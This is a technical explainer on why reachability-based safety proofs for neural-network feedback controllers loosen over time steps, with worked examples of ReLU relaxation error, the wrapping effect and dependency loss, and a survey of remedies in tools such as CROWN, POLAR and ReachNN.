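# Why safety guarantees for neural network controllers weaken over time steps, and how far the remedies scale

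## What does closed-loop verification ask that checking a single network does not?

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input from the current state. Researchers have trained such networks to race drones, drive cars and move legged robots. Because failures can injure people, engineers would like a mathematical proof, before deployment, that the system will stay out of dangerous states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes formal verification, which seeks such a proof, from falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system fail and guarantees nothing if it finds none. Most proofs for neural feedback loops cover a limited number of control steps, and they become harder to obtain as that number rises.

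Much of the early work on verifying neural networks studied a network on its own. A typical problem starts from one image, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and asks whether any permitted change alters the label that the network assigns. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, answered that question for a classifier of handwritten digits. They found a change that altered the label for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Here the analyst chooses the set of inputs beforehand, and the network runs once. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output helps to determine the next input, so the analyst can choose only the first set of inputs and must compute the later ones as part of the analysis.

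### The loop and its specifications

The physical system under control is the plant, and difference or differential equations describe it. Its state x is a list of numbers such as positions, angles and speeds. The controller π is a network that takes the state and returns a control input. In discrete time the two together form the closed loop

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))),

where f is the plant's update rule and k counts control steps. More realistic models add sensor noise and disturbances, so that one state can have many possible successors, but the structure stays the same.

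Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a small car as their running example. Its state has four variables: two coordinates, the steering angle and the speed. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons controls the steering and the speed. The car starts somewhere in a tiny box, with its first coordinate between 9.5 and 9.55 and its second between −4.5 and −4.45, and it should arrive in a somewhat larger box around the origin. The horizon, the time the guarantee covers, is 50 steps of 0.2 time units each. Simulating the car from one starting state is easy, but the guarantee must hold for all of the infinitely many starting states in the box.

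The natural object to study is therefore the reachable set R(k), which contains every state the loop can occupy at step k, given a set of initial states R(0). Applying the closed-loop rule to every state in R(k) gives R(k+1). An avoid specification requires that R(k) share no state with the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. For a reach specification, Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, requires that the whole of the last reachable set lie inside the goal. Akinwande and colleagues use a weaker version, in which each trajectory only has to enter the goal at some step, so a car that passes through its goal and drives on still satisfies it.

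### Why an overlap proves nothing

Computing R(k) exactly is usually infeasible for a nonlinear loop. Verification tools instead compute an enclosure (also called an over-approximation), a set that is guaranteed to contain R(k) and normally contains other states as well. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) explain that if the enclosures meet the specification, so do the true sets inside them. A method is sound if its "verified" answer is never wrong for the model it analyses, though that model may not match the real machine.

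An enclosure that avoids the unsafe states proves that the system is safe, but an enclosure that overlaps them does not prove that it is unsafe. Suppose a vehicle must stay short of a wall at position 10, and at step 20 its true possible positions fill the interval from 8 to 9. An enclosure from 7.5 to 9.6 proves that the vehicle is safe at that step. An enclosure from 7 to 10.4 is just as sound, but it overlaps the wall. The positions between 9 and 10.4 are artefacts of the computation, but the tool would return the same interval if the vehicle really could reach 10.2, so it must report "unknown". Reach specifications have the same weakness, since an enclosure that extends beyond the goal does not show whether any real trajectory ends up outside it.

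Simulation errs in the opposite direction. One simulated trajectory that hits the wall disproves the safety claim, but even a thousand safe ones cannot prove it, because the samples may have missed a starting state that leads to a collision.

A guarantee "weakens" over time steps when the enclosure of reachable states grows until it overlaps the unsafe set. From that step on there is no guarantee, even if the system is safe. If the overlap first occurs at step 31, a sound guarantee for the first 30 steps still holds.

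### One ReLU unit, exactly and approximately

To push a set of states through the loop, a tool must push it through the network. A feed-forward network alternates linear maps, which are easy to handle, with a nonlinear activation function that acts on each neuron separately. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), where z is the neuron's input, or pre-activation. Suppose z is known to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The unit outputs z if l ≥ 0 and zero if u ≤ 0, and in both cases it is called stable because it behaves linearly over the whole range. The difficulty comes entirely from unstable units, where l < 0 < u, because the function's kink at zero then falls inside the range.

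Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable unit exactly with one binary variable q. Writing y for the output, they require

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·q, y ≤ z − l(1 − q), q ∈ {0, 1}.

When q = 1, the first and last constraints force y to equal z, and when q = 0, the second and third force y to be zero. Everything is linear except the requirement that q be an integer, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a kind of optimisation problem for which good general-purpose solvers exist. The encoding is still in use. *SART* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the number of binary variables, starts from nearly the same constraints and also uses a binary variable only for units whose state the bounds do not determine.

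In exact verification, each binary variable can double the number of cases, and the underlying problem is NP-complete. Running times vary enormously in practice. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early exact solver of a different type, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues handled image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly, they say, because most of those units were stable over the small set of permitted images. When a controller's state set keeps widening, most units may not stay stable.

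The cheaper option is to give up exactness and let q take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint then forces q to be at least y/u, and putting this into the fourth gives, after some rearranging,

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies above the ReLU everywhere between them. For a lower bound, Zhang and colleagues use a line through the origin, y ≥ s·z, with any slope s from 0 to 1. They set s = 1 when u is at least |l| and s = 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the function small.

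The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For a range symmetric about zero, the gap grows in proportion to the width: it is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1, and 1 when l = −2 and u = 2. A range of width 2 that barely crosses zero has a much smaller gap, such as 0.095 when l = −0.1 and u = 1.9. But widening a given range on either side can only increase the gap, and it can also turn a stable unit into an unstable one.

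### From one unit to the whole network

Linear bound propagation extends these two lines to a complete network. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is its best-known form. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, replacing every activation with one of its two lines according to the sign of the weight in front of it. For an upper bound on the output, a unit with a positive weight gets its upper line and a unit with a negative weight gets its lower line. The result is a linear function of the network's input that lies above the true output for every permitted input. Exchanging the lines gives a linear function that lies below it. The maximum of a linear function over a box has a closed formula, so the method needs no optimisation solver. It does need l and u for every neuron, which it obtains by running the same computation for each earlier layer in turn. Zhang and colleagues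 needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

A toy controller shows both the strength of the method and its limit. Let π(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). Its output is 0 for x below −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Take x between −1 and 1. The first unit is stable because its input is never negative, so it equals x + 1. Replacing the second unit by its lower line x gives the upper bound (x + 1) − x = 1. Replacing it by its upper line (x + 1)/2 gives the lower bound (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. Plain interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2, because it bounds each unit by two numbers without accounting for their shared dependence on x.

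If the input range doubles, to x between −2 and 2, the true outputs still fill the interval from 0 to 1, but the first unit becomes unstable and the second has a larger gap than before. The same procedure now gives an upper bound of 1.5 − x/4 and a lower bound of x/2, so the computed output range is −1 to 2. Doubling the width of the input set has tripled the width of the bounds. Newer versions of the method tune the slopes of the lower lines, which narrows the interval to −0.5 to 1.5 in this example, still wider than the true range.

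### Errors that come back as inputs

Checking a single network introduces this looseness only once, but in a closed loop it carries over into the next step. A wider set of states loosens the bounds on the network's output, which is the control input. Those looser bounds widen the enclosure of the next state, which is the input set for the following step. Everett writes that "conservatism about NN outputs compounds as time advances". He shows this on one of the simplest plants, a double integrator (a position and a velocity, with the control input acting as acceleration), under a network with two layers of five neurons. He compared the area of each method's enclosure with that of the smallest box around the sampled states, and every method became looser with time. Everett and colleagues point out that a large initial set makes the problem worse because the relaxation of the network is already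 loose at the first step.

A wider state set also affects the exact encoding, but by making it larger. More units are unstable, and each of those needs a binary variable. Encoding several steps in one problem adds another copy of the network for each step. For the car above, 50 copies of a network with 500 hidden neurons could require up to 25,000 binary variables.

Enclosures grow partly because the network bounds are loose. They also grow because a simple shape such as a box fits the true set of reachable states badly (the wrapping effect), and because tools lose the relations between quantities that depend on the same state. The true set may itself grow, since the plant can drive neighbouring states apart. A physical plant keeps moving between the controller's readings of the state, so a tool has to bound that motion too.

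Existing tools fall broadly into two families, which *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls propagative and combinatorial. Propagative tools such as CORA and POLAR carry a set forward through the network and plant step by step, represented, for example, as a zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope) or a Taylor model (a polynomial with an interval added to cover its error). They are comparatively fast but lose precision as they go. Combinatorial tools such as OVERTVerify and OvertPoly write the network and plant as constraints in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). They encode the ReLUs exactly, but they must enclose a nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear bounds, and they become too slow for large networks. The division is no longer strict, since CLIPPER, a tool by the same three researchers, applies linear bound propagation to the whole loop and splits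 the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose to decide it.

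## Why can an enclosure grow while the true set of states does not?

Some of the growth has nothing to do with neural networks and appears even when a single known matrix describes the whole loop. In the 1960s Ramon Moore used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to solve differential equations with guaranteed error bounds. On some problems the bounds grew rapidly although the solutions stayed small. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, date Moore's first account of the cause, the wrapping effect, to 1965. A simple shape that encloses all the true states also includes extra ones, which become part of the input to the next step.

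The usual simple enclosure is a box, which gives one range for each state variable, so its sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. If the true set at some step is a tilted square, the smallest box around it has four corners that no trajectory reaches. At the next step the tool cannot distinguish those corner states from the real ones, so it moves them all forward and draws a new box around the larger result. Each box is sound and is the smallest box for the set it was given, but the boxes can still grow without bound.

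### Moore's rotating square

Moore's classic example is a frictionless oscillator with position x and velocity y, which obeys x′ = y and y′ = −x. In a plot of velocity against position, every state circles the origin at the same constant rate, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size or shape. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) follows a square 0.1 wide. Rotating a square through an angle θ and enclosing the result in a box aligned with the axes multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 at 45 degrees. The next step rotates the whole box, so the factor applies again. After eight 45-degree steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, 1.6 instead of 0.1, and covers 256 times the area.

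An engineer with an inaccurate simulation would normally shorten the time step. Here that makes the result worse:

| Steps per revolution | Turn per step | Widening per revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 36 | 10° | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 480 |
| ever more | towards 0° | towards 535 |

For a small angle θ, in radians, the growth factor per step is close to 1 + θ. A revolution takes 2π/θ steps, so as θ shrinks, the total growth over a revolution tends to e^(2π), or about 535. Each wrapping enlarges the enclosure less, but there are more of them. Quarter turns cause no growth, because a square turned by 90 degrees is upright again. Steps that long are rarely possible, however. As Neher and colleagues explain, Moore's method first needs a rough enclosure of the motion during the step, and the standard way of finding one works only if the step is short.

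### A stable loop whose boxes diverge

A controller is normally meant to shrink the set of states by drawing neighbouring states together. Suppose that each step turns the state by 45 degrees and also multiplies it by 0.9. After 20 steps, the true square has shrunk to 0.9²⁰, about 0.12 of its original width. The enclosing box grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2, about 1.27, at each step. After 20 steps it is about 124 times its original width, which makes it 1,024 times as wide as the true square in each direction.

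The general rule follows from how a matrix acts on a box. Let the loop be x(k+1) = A·x(k), and let w(k) list the widths of the box at step k. The i-th new variable is a sum of terms a_ij·x_j. In a box each x_j can take any value in its range regardless of the others, so the width of the sum is the sum of |a_ij|·w_j. Hence

w(k+1) = |A|·w(k),

where |A| is the matrix of absolute values. The true set shrinks to a point if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The boxes shrink to a point from every starting box only if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1, which is a stricter condition. For the shrinking rotation the two numbers are 0.9 and 1.27.

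*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives an example from signal processing, a filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last one minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. The filter's matrix A has a spectral radius of 0.949, but |A|, the matrix of its entries' absolute values, has one of 2.208. In ordinary arithmetic the output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic the initial width of 0.1 grows to 117 after 10 steps and about 10³³ after 100. Successive values of the filter rise and fall together, so the two terms largely cancel when subtracted, but a box also contains pairs with a high last value and a low earlier one, for which the terms cancel less.

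Minus signs are hard to avoid in control because a controller works by pushing against deviations. One example is a system with a position and a velocity, updated every 0.2 time units, where the acceleration is −1 times the position minus 1.5 times the velocity. The closed-loop matrix A has rows (0.98, 0.17) and (−0.2, 0.7). Its spectral radius is about 0.85, so the true set shrinks by about 15% per step in the long run. The spectral radius of |A| is about 1.07, so the box eventually grows by about 7% per step. A proof based on boxes would therefore fail over a long enough horizon, even though this controller is linear and has no network bounds that could be loose.

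Boxing less often can keep the enclosure from growing. Revol tested a scheme that raises A to a power k for which the spectral radius of |A^k| is below 1, and then boxes only every k-th state. Such a power always exists when the true system contracts. In the shrinking rotation, k = 2 is enough because two steps make a quarter turn. The scheme converged and was among the fastest in her experiments. Revol calls it ad hoc because it relies on the same matrix acting at every step, but multi-step analysis of neural loops uses a similar idea.

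### Turning the axes with the set

The older remedies keep the box but move its axes. The parallelepiped method stores the set as a centre c, a matrix M whose columns are the current axes, and a box r of coordinates along those axes. A linear step T changes c to Tc and M to TM but leaves r unchanged, so it maps the existing set without any wrapping. Only new errors, such as rounding, need converting into the new axes, which the tool does by multiplying them by the inverse of TM before adding them to r.

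This works well for a pure rotation, but many systems contract faster in one direction than in another. Repeated multiplication by T then turns all the axes towards the slowest-shrinking direction until they are almost parallel. If two axes are one degree apart, covering an error of size 1 at right angles to them requires coordinates of about 57 along both. Small errors then dominate the enclosure. According to Neher and colleagues, the method works well only if all eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude, and they call its breakdown "a rule rather than an exception".

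Rudolf Lohner's answer, from the 1980s, was to keep the axes at right angles. At each step the tool

1. computes the moved axes TM and sorts them by the length of the corresponding edges of the set, longest first;
2. factors the sorted matrix as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has only zeros below its diagonal;
3. takes Q as the new axes, so that the first axis lies along the longest edge;
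4. puts a box, in these axes, around the old set and the new errors.

The fourth step still wraps the set, but in a box oriented to fit it. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so converting errors to the box's coordinates no longer greatly enlarges them. R is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and taking absolute values does not change their size. This removes the gap between A and |A| that made the plain boxes grow. Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, therefore treat wrapping as a question of the method's numerical stability rather than geometry.

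Zhang measured the difference on the rotating square by covering the true set with small boxes to within 0.02 at nine moments of one revolution. When the underlying calculation used Lohner's axes, 85 boxes were enough every time, but with upright boxes the required number rose during the revolution, even though the square had not changed. Researchers still use Lohner's technique, and *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) describes the QR version as the most commonly used one.

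Revol's results for Lohner's method are less favourable. On 10-dimensional test matrices that contract but whose entrywise absolute values do not, all the coordinate-change methods she tried, including the one she labels as Lohner's, diverged after 30 or 40 iterations. The implementation may be the reason, because her iteration takes its axes from only the latest factor Q of a running factorisation, whereas Lohner's method uses the product of all the factors so far.

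### Storing more directions

A box or parallelepiped in n dimensions has n edge directions. A zonotope can have any number. It consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, with every α_i between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g_i are the generators. A linear map A sends this set exactly to the zonotope with centre Ac and generators Ag_i. Adding an independent disturbance that lies in another zonotope is exact as well, since the tool just appends the second list of generators to the first. The shrinking rotation therefore poses no difficulty, and neither does the rotation with a disturbance at every step.

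The list of generators grows, however, because a disturbance box in n dimensions adds n of them per step. A system with 6 variables that starts from a box has 306 generators after 50 steps. Tools cap the number by order reduction, where the order is the number of generators divided by n. A common rule, which Antoine Girard proposed in 2005, replaces generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis with one box around their sum. That box has only n generators, but wrapping the old ones in it can enlarge the set. For example, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) span a tilted square of area 8, and the box that replaces them has area 16. Reducing the whole zonotope to a box at every step would be Moore's original method. With a higher cap, a tool wraps only the smaller generators and carries the large ones forward exactly. Wolfgang Kühn had used the same principle in 1998 to enclose orbits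 of dynamical systems in zonotopes.

In Revol's experiments, affine arithmetic, which tracks shared error terms as a zonotope does, kept the 10-dimensional iterations convergent but took more than 8 seconds, while the QR methods took about 0.02 seconds. In 100 dimensions, affine arithmetic took over 70 seconds and eventually lost convergence too.

For linear systems Girard, Colas Le Guernic and Oded Maler found in 2006 that the tool need not feed any wrapped set back into the loop. Let the reachable sets obey Ω(k+1) = AΩ(k) ⊕ V, where V is a known set of possible inputs and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Unrolling the rule gives

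Ω(k) = AᵏΩ(0) ⊕ V ⊕ AV ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹V.

The scheme keeps three objects: the moved initial set AᵏΩ(0), the moved input set AᵏV, and the running sum of the input sets so far. The first two never gain generators, because the tool only multiplies them by A. The sum can be stored as a plain box. At each step the tool computes the box around the current AᵏV and adds it to the sum. The sum is never multiplied by A afterwards, so the extra volume from boxing is not rotated and boxed again. The result is the tightest possible box around the summed input sets, because the box around a sum of sets equals the sum of their boxes. In the shrinking rotation with a square disturbance, the disturbances together never contribute more than about 12 times the width of a single one. Re-boxing the whole state at every step would make the enclosure for the same system diverge.

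### With a network in the loop

All of these remedies depend on the loop being a known linear map, or close to one. Linear bound propagation provides something similar by writing the network's output over the current enclosure as Kx + b + e, where K and b are fixed for that step and e is an unknown error within computed limits. If the plant is linear, the next state is then a linear function of x plus an error term. But K changes from step to step, and the limits on e depend on the enclosure's width.

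A neural loop undermines the scheme of Girard, Le Guernic and Maler, which needs the input set V before the calculation starts. In such a loop, V includes the relaxation error, which the tool cannot bound until it has the enclosure of the current state. A wide enclosure therefore still leads to a loose error bound, which widens the next enclosure, even if no box rotates.

A contrived loop with one state variable isolates this effect, because an interval fits a one-dimensional range exactly and wrapping cannot occur. Let the update be 0.9x + 0.25·ReLU(x) − 0.25·ReLU(x), where the two ReLU terms come from separate neurons. They cancel, so the true system multiplies x by 0.9. Over the range from −r to r, a zonotope tool replaces each ReLU by x/2 + r/4 with an error of up to r/4 either way. The linear parts still cancel, but the tool assigns the errors to different generators, so they add up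 to r/8 instead of cancelling. The enclosure therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.125 = 1.025 per step and more than triples in 50 steps, while the true range shrinks to about half a percent of its original size. A better enclosure shape cannot prevent this growth, because the error arises inside the network.

The relaxation also makes the set take more storage. If the tool carries a zonotope through the network neuron by neuron, every unstable ReLU adds a generator. The network for the car that Akinwande and colleagues studied has 500 hidden neurons, so 50 steps could add 25,000 generators. The tool then has to reduce the zonotope's order, which reintroduces wrapping. Lohner's method has a comparable weakness. At every step, the new error is a box that must be enclosed in the rotated axes, and it is usually far larger than the rounding errors the method originally had to absorb.

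A ReLU network also bends the set, because it applies different linear maps on the two sides of each kink. Parallelepipeds and zonotopes are convex, so they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Zhang illustrates the problem with an older example by Eijgenraam, in which a straight segment of starting states, from −1 to 1, bends within one time unit into the parabola y = x². Every convex set around that arc must include the point (0, 1), halfway between its ends. The nearest true state is 0.618 away, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. This gap remains even if the tool computes the motion exactly. A union of small boxes can follow the curve, but Zhang needed 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

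Taylor models can follow a curved set because their main part is a polynomial. Neher and colleagues show that the problem persists in the remainder, the interval that covers the polynomial's error. In the basic version of the method, the remainder passes from step to step as Moore's boxes do and obeys the same |A| rule. In their example of a small nonlinear system, the remainder of the first variable widens from 0.00013 to 0.00028 between the first step and the second. This is small compared with the initial set, which is 0.1 wide, but the growth is often exponential. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, who developed Taylor models for this purpose, added two corrections. One absorbs the remainder into the polynomial; it resembles the parallelepiped method and fails in the same ways. The other stabilises the axes much as Lohner's method does.

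Many tools for neural loops use simpler shapes than these. Everett and colleagues enclose each reachable set in a box or a polytope whose facet directions the analyst chooses beforehand. The tool computes a bound on how far the next set can extend in each direction, so every extra facet requires another bound. Extra facets can cut off corners that a box would include, but their directions do not turn with the set unless the analyst plans for it.

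Wrapping can occur even when the network is encoded exactly. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, use a mixed-integer program for the exact encoding but record the result as a box, with a minimum and a maximum for each state variable. They report that error accumulates quickly when each step starts from the previous box, and they attribute this to the wrapping effect.

In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) show how soon this can matter for a double integrator whose controller has hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons. When they computed the boxes one step at a time, the fifth box already overlapped the forbidden region. When they computed the fifth box directly from the initial set, with no boxes in between, it did not overlap. Both enclosures are boxes, so the comparison does not measure how much a zonotope would have helped.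 Less wrapping explains only part of the improvement, because bounds that reach back to the initial set also preserve the relation between each state and the control input that the network computes from it.

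## What is lost when the controller and the plant are bounded separately?

A plant has one state variable, x, and its next state is x⁺ = x + u. The controller u = −0.5x halves every deviation from zero. If x lies in [−1, 1], a tool that analyses the controller first finds that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If it passes only this range to the plant analysis, that analysis has to allow every combination of x and u, so the enclosure for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. Substituting the formula for u first gives x⁺ = 0.5x and the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

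The wider interval reaches 1.5 because the tool allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 to occur together, although the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. This is an example of dependency loss, in which the tool bounds two quantities as if they were independent even though both depend on the same state.

If the tool repeats the separate calculation, the enclosure becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, while the true range halves. After ten steps the enclosure extends to about ±58 and the true range to about ±0.001. The stabilising controller gets the same enclosure as u = +0.5x, which has the same output range but drives the state away from zero. Stronger control makes the enclosure grow faster. With u = −kx, the true range changes by a factor of |1 − k| per step and the separate enclosure by 1 + k, so a controller with k = 1 appears to double the range, although it brings every state to zero in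 one step.

Some tools nevertheless bounded the controller and the plant separately, because they could then combine an existing network verifier with an existing reachability tool for the plant. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of NNV, which combines its own analysis of the network with CORA's zonotope methods for the plant. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) notes that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary that can choose the worst output in its range whatever the state.

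### Why a better shape does not help

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, attribute the loose results of such combinations to the wrapping effect. Wrapping often occurs together with the error in the example above, but the two have different causes. The example has only one state variable, so there is nothing to wrap. The error arises because x appears twice in the calculation, once directly and once through u.

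The same loss occurs in ordinary algebra. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) compares (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the first, which is exact, but [−1, 4] for the second, because it lets x² and 2x take their lowest values at different x. In the loop with two cancelling ReLU terms, this dependency loss occurred inside the network, so the enclosure grew although the true range shrank.

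In a system with several variables, wrapping and dependency loss add up. In the earlier loop with a position and a velocity, wrapping alone made the box grow by about 7% per step. If the tool also bounds the control input (the acceleration) separately from the state, the box grows by about 42% per step. Most of that growth comes from dependency loss, which turning the axes of the box would not remove.

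### Recovering the relation in an interval method

Jafarpour and colleagues keep the box but recover part of the relation between state and control. Their basic tool is the inclusion function, which takes a box of inputs and returns bounds on a function's output over that box. They work in continuous time, where a variable's upper limit needs to rise only if some state on the corresponding face of the box is moving outwards. They therefore use the inclusion function to bound the rate of change on each face rather than over the whole box. A box in n dimensions has n lower and n upper limits, so one trajectory of a system with 2n variables gives a box that encloses the reachable states at every moment.

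The result depends on how the tool bounds the control input on a face. The authors compare three ways by hand on a small linear system:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

They ask for which boxes, with |x₁| ≤ a and |x₂| ≤ b, each method can prove that no trajectory leaves. On the face x₁ = a, all three methods need a/b to be at least 0.5. They differ on the face x₂ = b, where x₂′ must not be positive:

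- The separate method uses the range of u over the whole box, which reaches 3a + 3b. Its bound on x₂′ is then 4a + b. This is always positive, so no box passes.
- The interconnection-based method bounds u only on the face, where x₂ = b and u is at most 3a − 3b. Its bound on x₂′ is 4a − 5b, so boxes with a/b up to 1.25 pass.
- The interaction-based method combines the formulas first, which gives x₂′ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. Its bound is 2a − 5b, and boxes with a/b up to 2.5 pass.

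This plant is stable even without a controller, and the controller makes it converge faster. The separate method cannot verify a single box.

With a real network there is no formula to substitute, so the interaction-based method combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's partial derivatives. It adds the coefficients that belong to the same state variable before computing the worst case. The interconnection-based method evaluates the network bounds on each face of the box of states and passes the resulting range to any inclusion function for the plant, so it doesn't need the derivative bounds.

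Jafarpour and colleagues also tested the methods on a nonlinear bicycle model with four state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The separate method was the fastest but had low accuracy. Interconnection was more accurate and took slightly longer. Interaction was notably slower and more accurate over short horizons, but its accuracy deteriorated over longer ones, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to looser bounds on the plant's derivatives. Joint bounding therefore has its own feedback problem, because a wider box gives looser derivative bounds, which widen the next box. Intersecting the two enclosures worked better than using either alone.

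An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), shows that closer tracking takes more computation. One version of its method computes CROWN's linear functions once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face, while another runs CROWN separately for each face. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that the second version's boxes always lie inside those of the first, but the second version needs n runs of CROWN per integration step instead of one.

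Interconnection preserves only the relation between u and the variable that is fixed on the face. In the hand-worked example, it bounds x₁ and −3x₁ independently, which gives 4a instead of 2a. Interaction keeps the first-order relation between u and every variable, but its result is still a box, which discards the relations among the state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even the tightest possible bounds at each instant can leave an error proportional to the size of the initial box.

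### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Another group of tools gives the plant analysis an approximate formula for the controller's output instead of a range. Suppose a tool has proved that the network's output never differs from −0.5x by more than 0.1. In the one-variable example, the next state is then 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1, so it lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. Separate bounding would give [−1.6, 1.6] from the same information, because it treats the whole output, rather than only the error, as independent of the state.

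Sherlock, a tool that first computed output ranges of ReLU networks by mixed-integer programming, moved to this approach in 2019. Its successor, by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, fits a piecewise polynomial to the network and bounds the error. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, extended the idea beyond ReLU to any network with a known Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. One control step proceeds as follows:

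1. The tool puts a box around the current set of states.
2. It evaluates the network on a grid of points in the box and builds a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the grid values whose weights vary smoothly with x.
3. It bounds the largest difference ε between polynomial and network. It can do so by comparing them at sample points and using the Lipschitz constant to limit the error in between.
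4. It describes the control input as the polynomial plus an error between −ε and ε, and substitutes its current description of the state into the polynomial.
5. It computes the plant's motion over the control period with this input.

The fourth step makes the control input a function of the initial state, like the plant's state, so related terms can cancel in the fifth. Huang and colleagues say that this "can partially keep the variable dependencies". Some of the loss occurs because the box in the first step contains states that the system cannot reach, and ε has to cover those too. The tool also discards information about how the approximation error varies with the state.

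The method's main weakness is that a polynomial of degree d in each of n variables requires evaluating the network on a grid of (d + 1)ⁿ points. For degree 3, that is 16 points with two state variables, 4,096 with six and about 17 million with twelve. The POLAR paper, which shares several authors with ReachNN, says that approximating the whole network this way does not scale beyond a few inputs.

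### Carrying Taylor models through the layers

POLAR avoids the large grid by approximating each neuron separately. It represents every quantity as a Taylor model, a polynomial plus a remainder interval. To add two Taylor models, the tool adds the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and drops all terms above a chosen degree. The new remainder bounds the dropped terms and every product that involves an old remainder. The polynomials' variables are the initial values of the state. The polynomials for the state after 20 steps and for the control input computed from it therefore share the same variables, so their terms can cancel when the tool adds them.

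An earlier tool, Verisig, brought the controller into the plant analysis by converting the whole network into an equivalent dynamical system, which is possible because the sigmoid function solves a quadratic differential equation. It then passed this system to a standard reachability tool. According to Huang and colleagues, this did not scale beyond very small networks. Verisig 2.0 carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer, with the two corrections that Berz and Makino introduced for the remainder. It approximates each activation by a Taylor expansion, which requires derivatives, so it cannot handle ReLU.

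At each layer, POLAR multiplies the Taylor models of the previous layer's outputs by the weights and adds the biases. It then finds the range of each neuron's input and approximates the activation over that range by a polynomial in one variable, either a Taylor expansion or a Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial also works for ReLU. POLAR substitutes the neuron's input into this polynomial and adds the approximation error to the remainder. The output of the last layer is the control input, which goes into the plant's differential equation as in ReachNN.

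For ReLU, the error bound is exact. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below it, and for ReLU the gap is largest at the kink. POLAR shifts the polynomial down by half that gap, so the maximum error is the same above and below. If the neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree 1 has a maximum error of ±0.25. Degree 2 reduces this to ±0.125, but degree 4 only reduces it to about ±0.094. Higher degrees help less and less because a smooth curve fits a kink badly.

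Dependency loss can still occur in the remainders. Suppose the network's output in the one-variable loop differs from −0.5x by up to 0.1 at every step. After one step the state is 0.5x₀ ± 0.1, where x₀ is the initial state. The network then outputs −0.25x₀ ± 0.15, because it halves the old remainder and adds a new error of up to 0.1. When the tool adds the state and the output, the polynomial parts combine to 0.25x₀. The correct remainder is ±0.15, because the controller partly cancels the old error, but basic Taylor-model arithmetic adds the two remainders and gets ±0.25. The remainder therefore grows as the whole interval did under separate bounding, reaching about ±11 after ten steps. If the tool kept track of the old errors, the remainder would stay below ±0.2.

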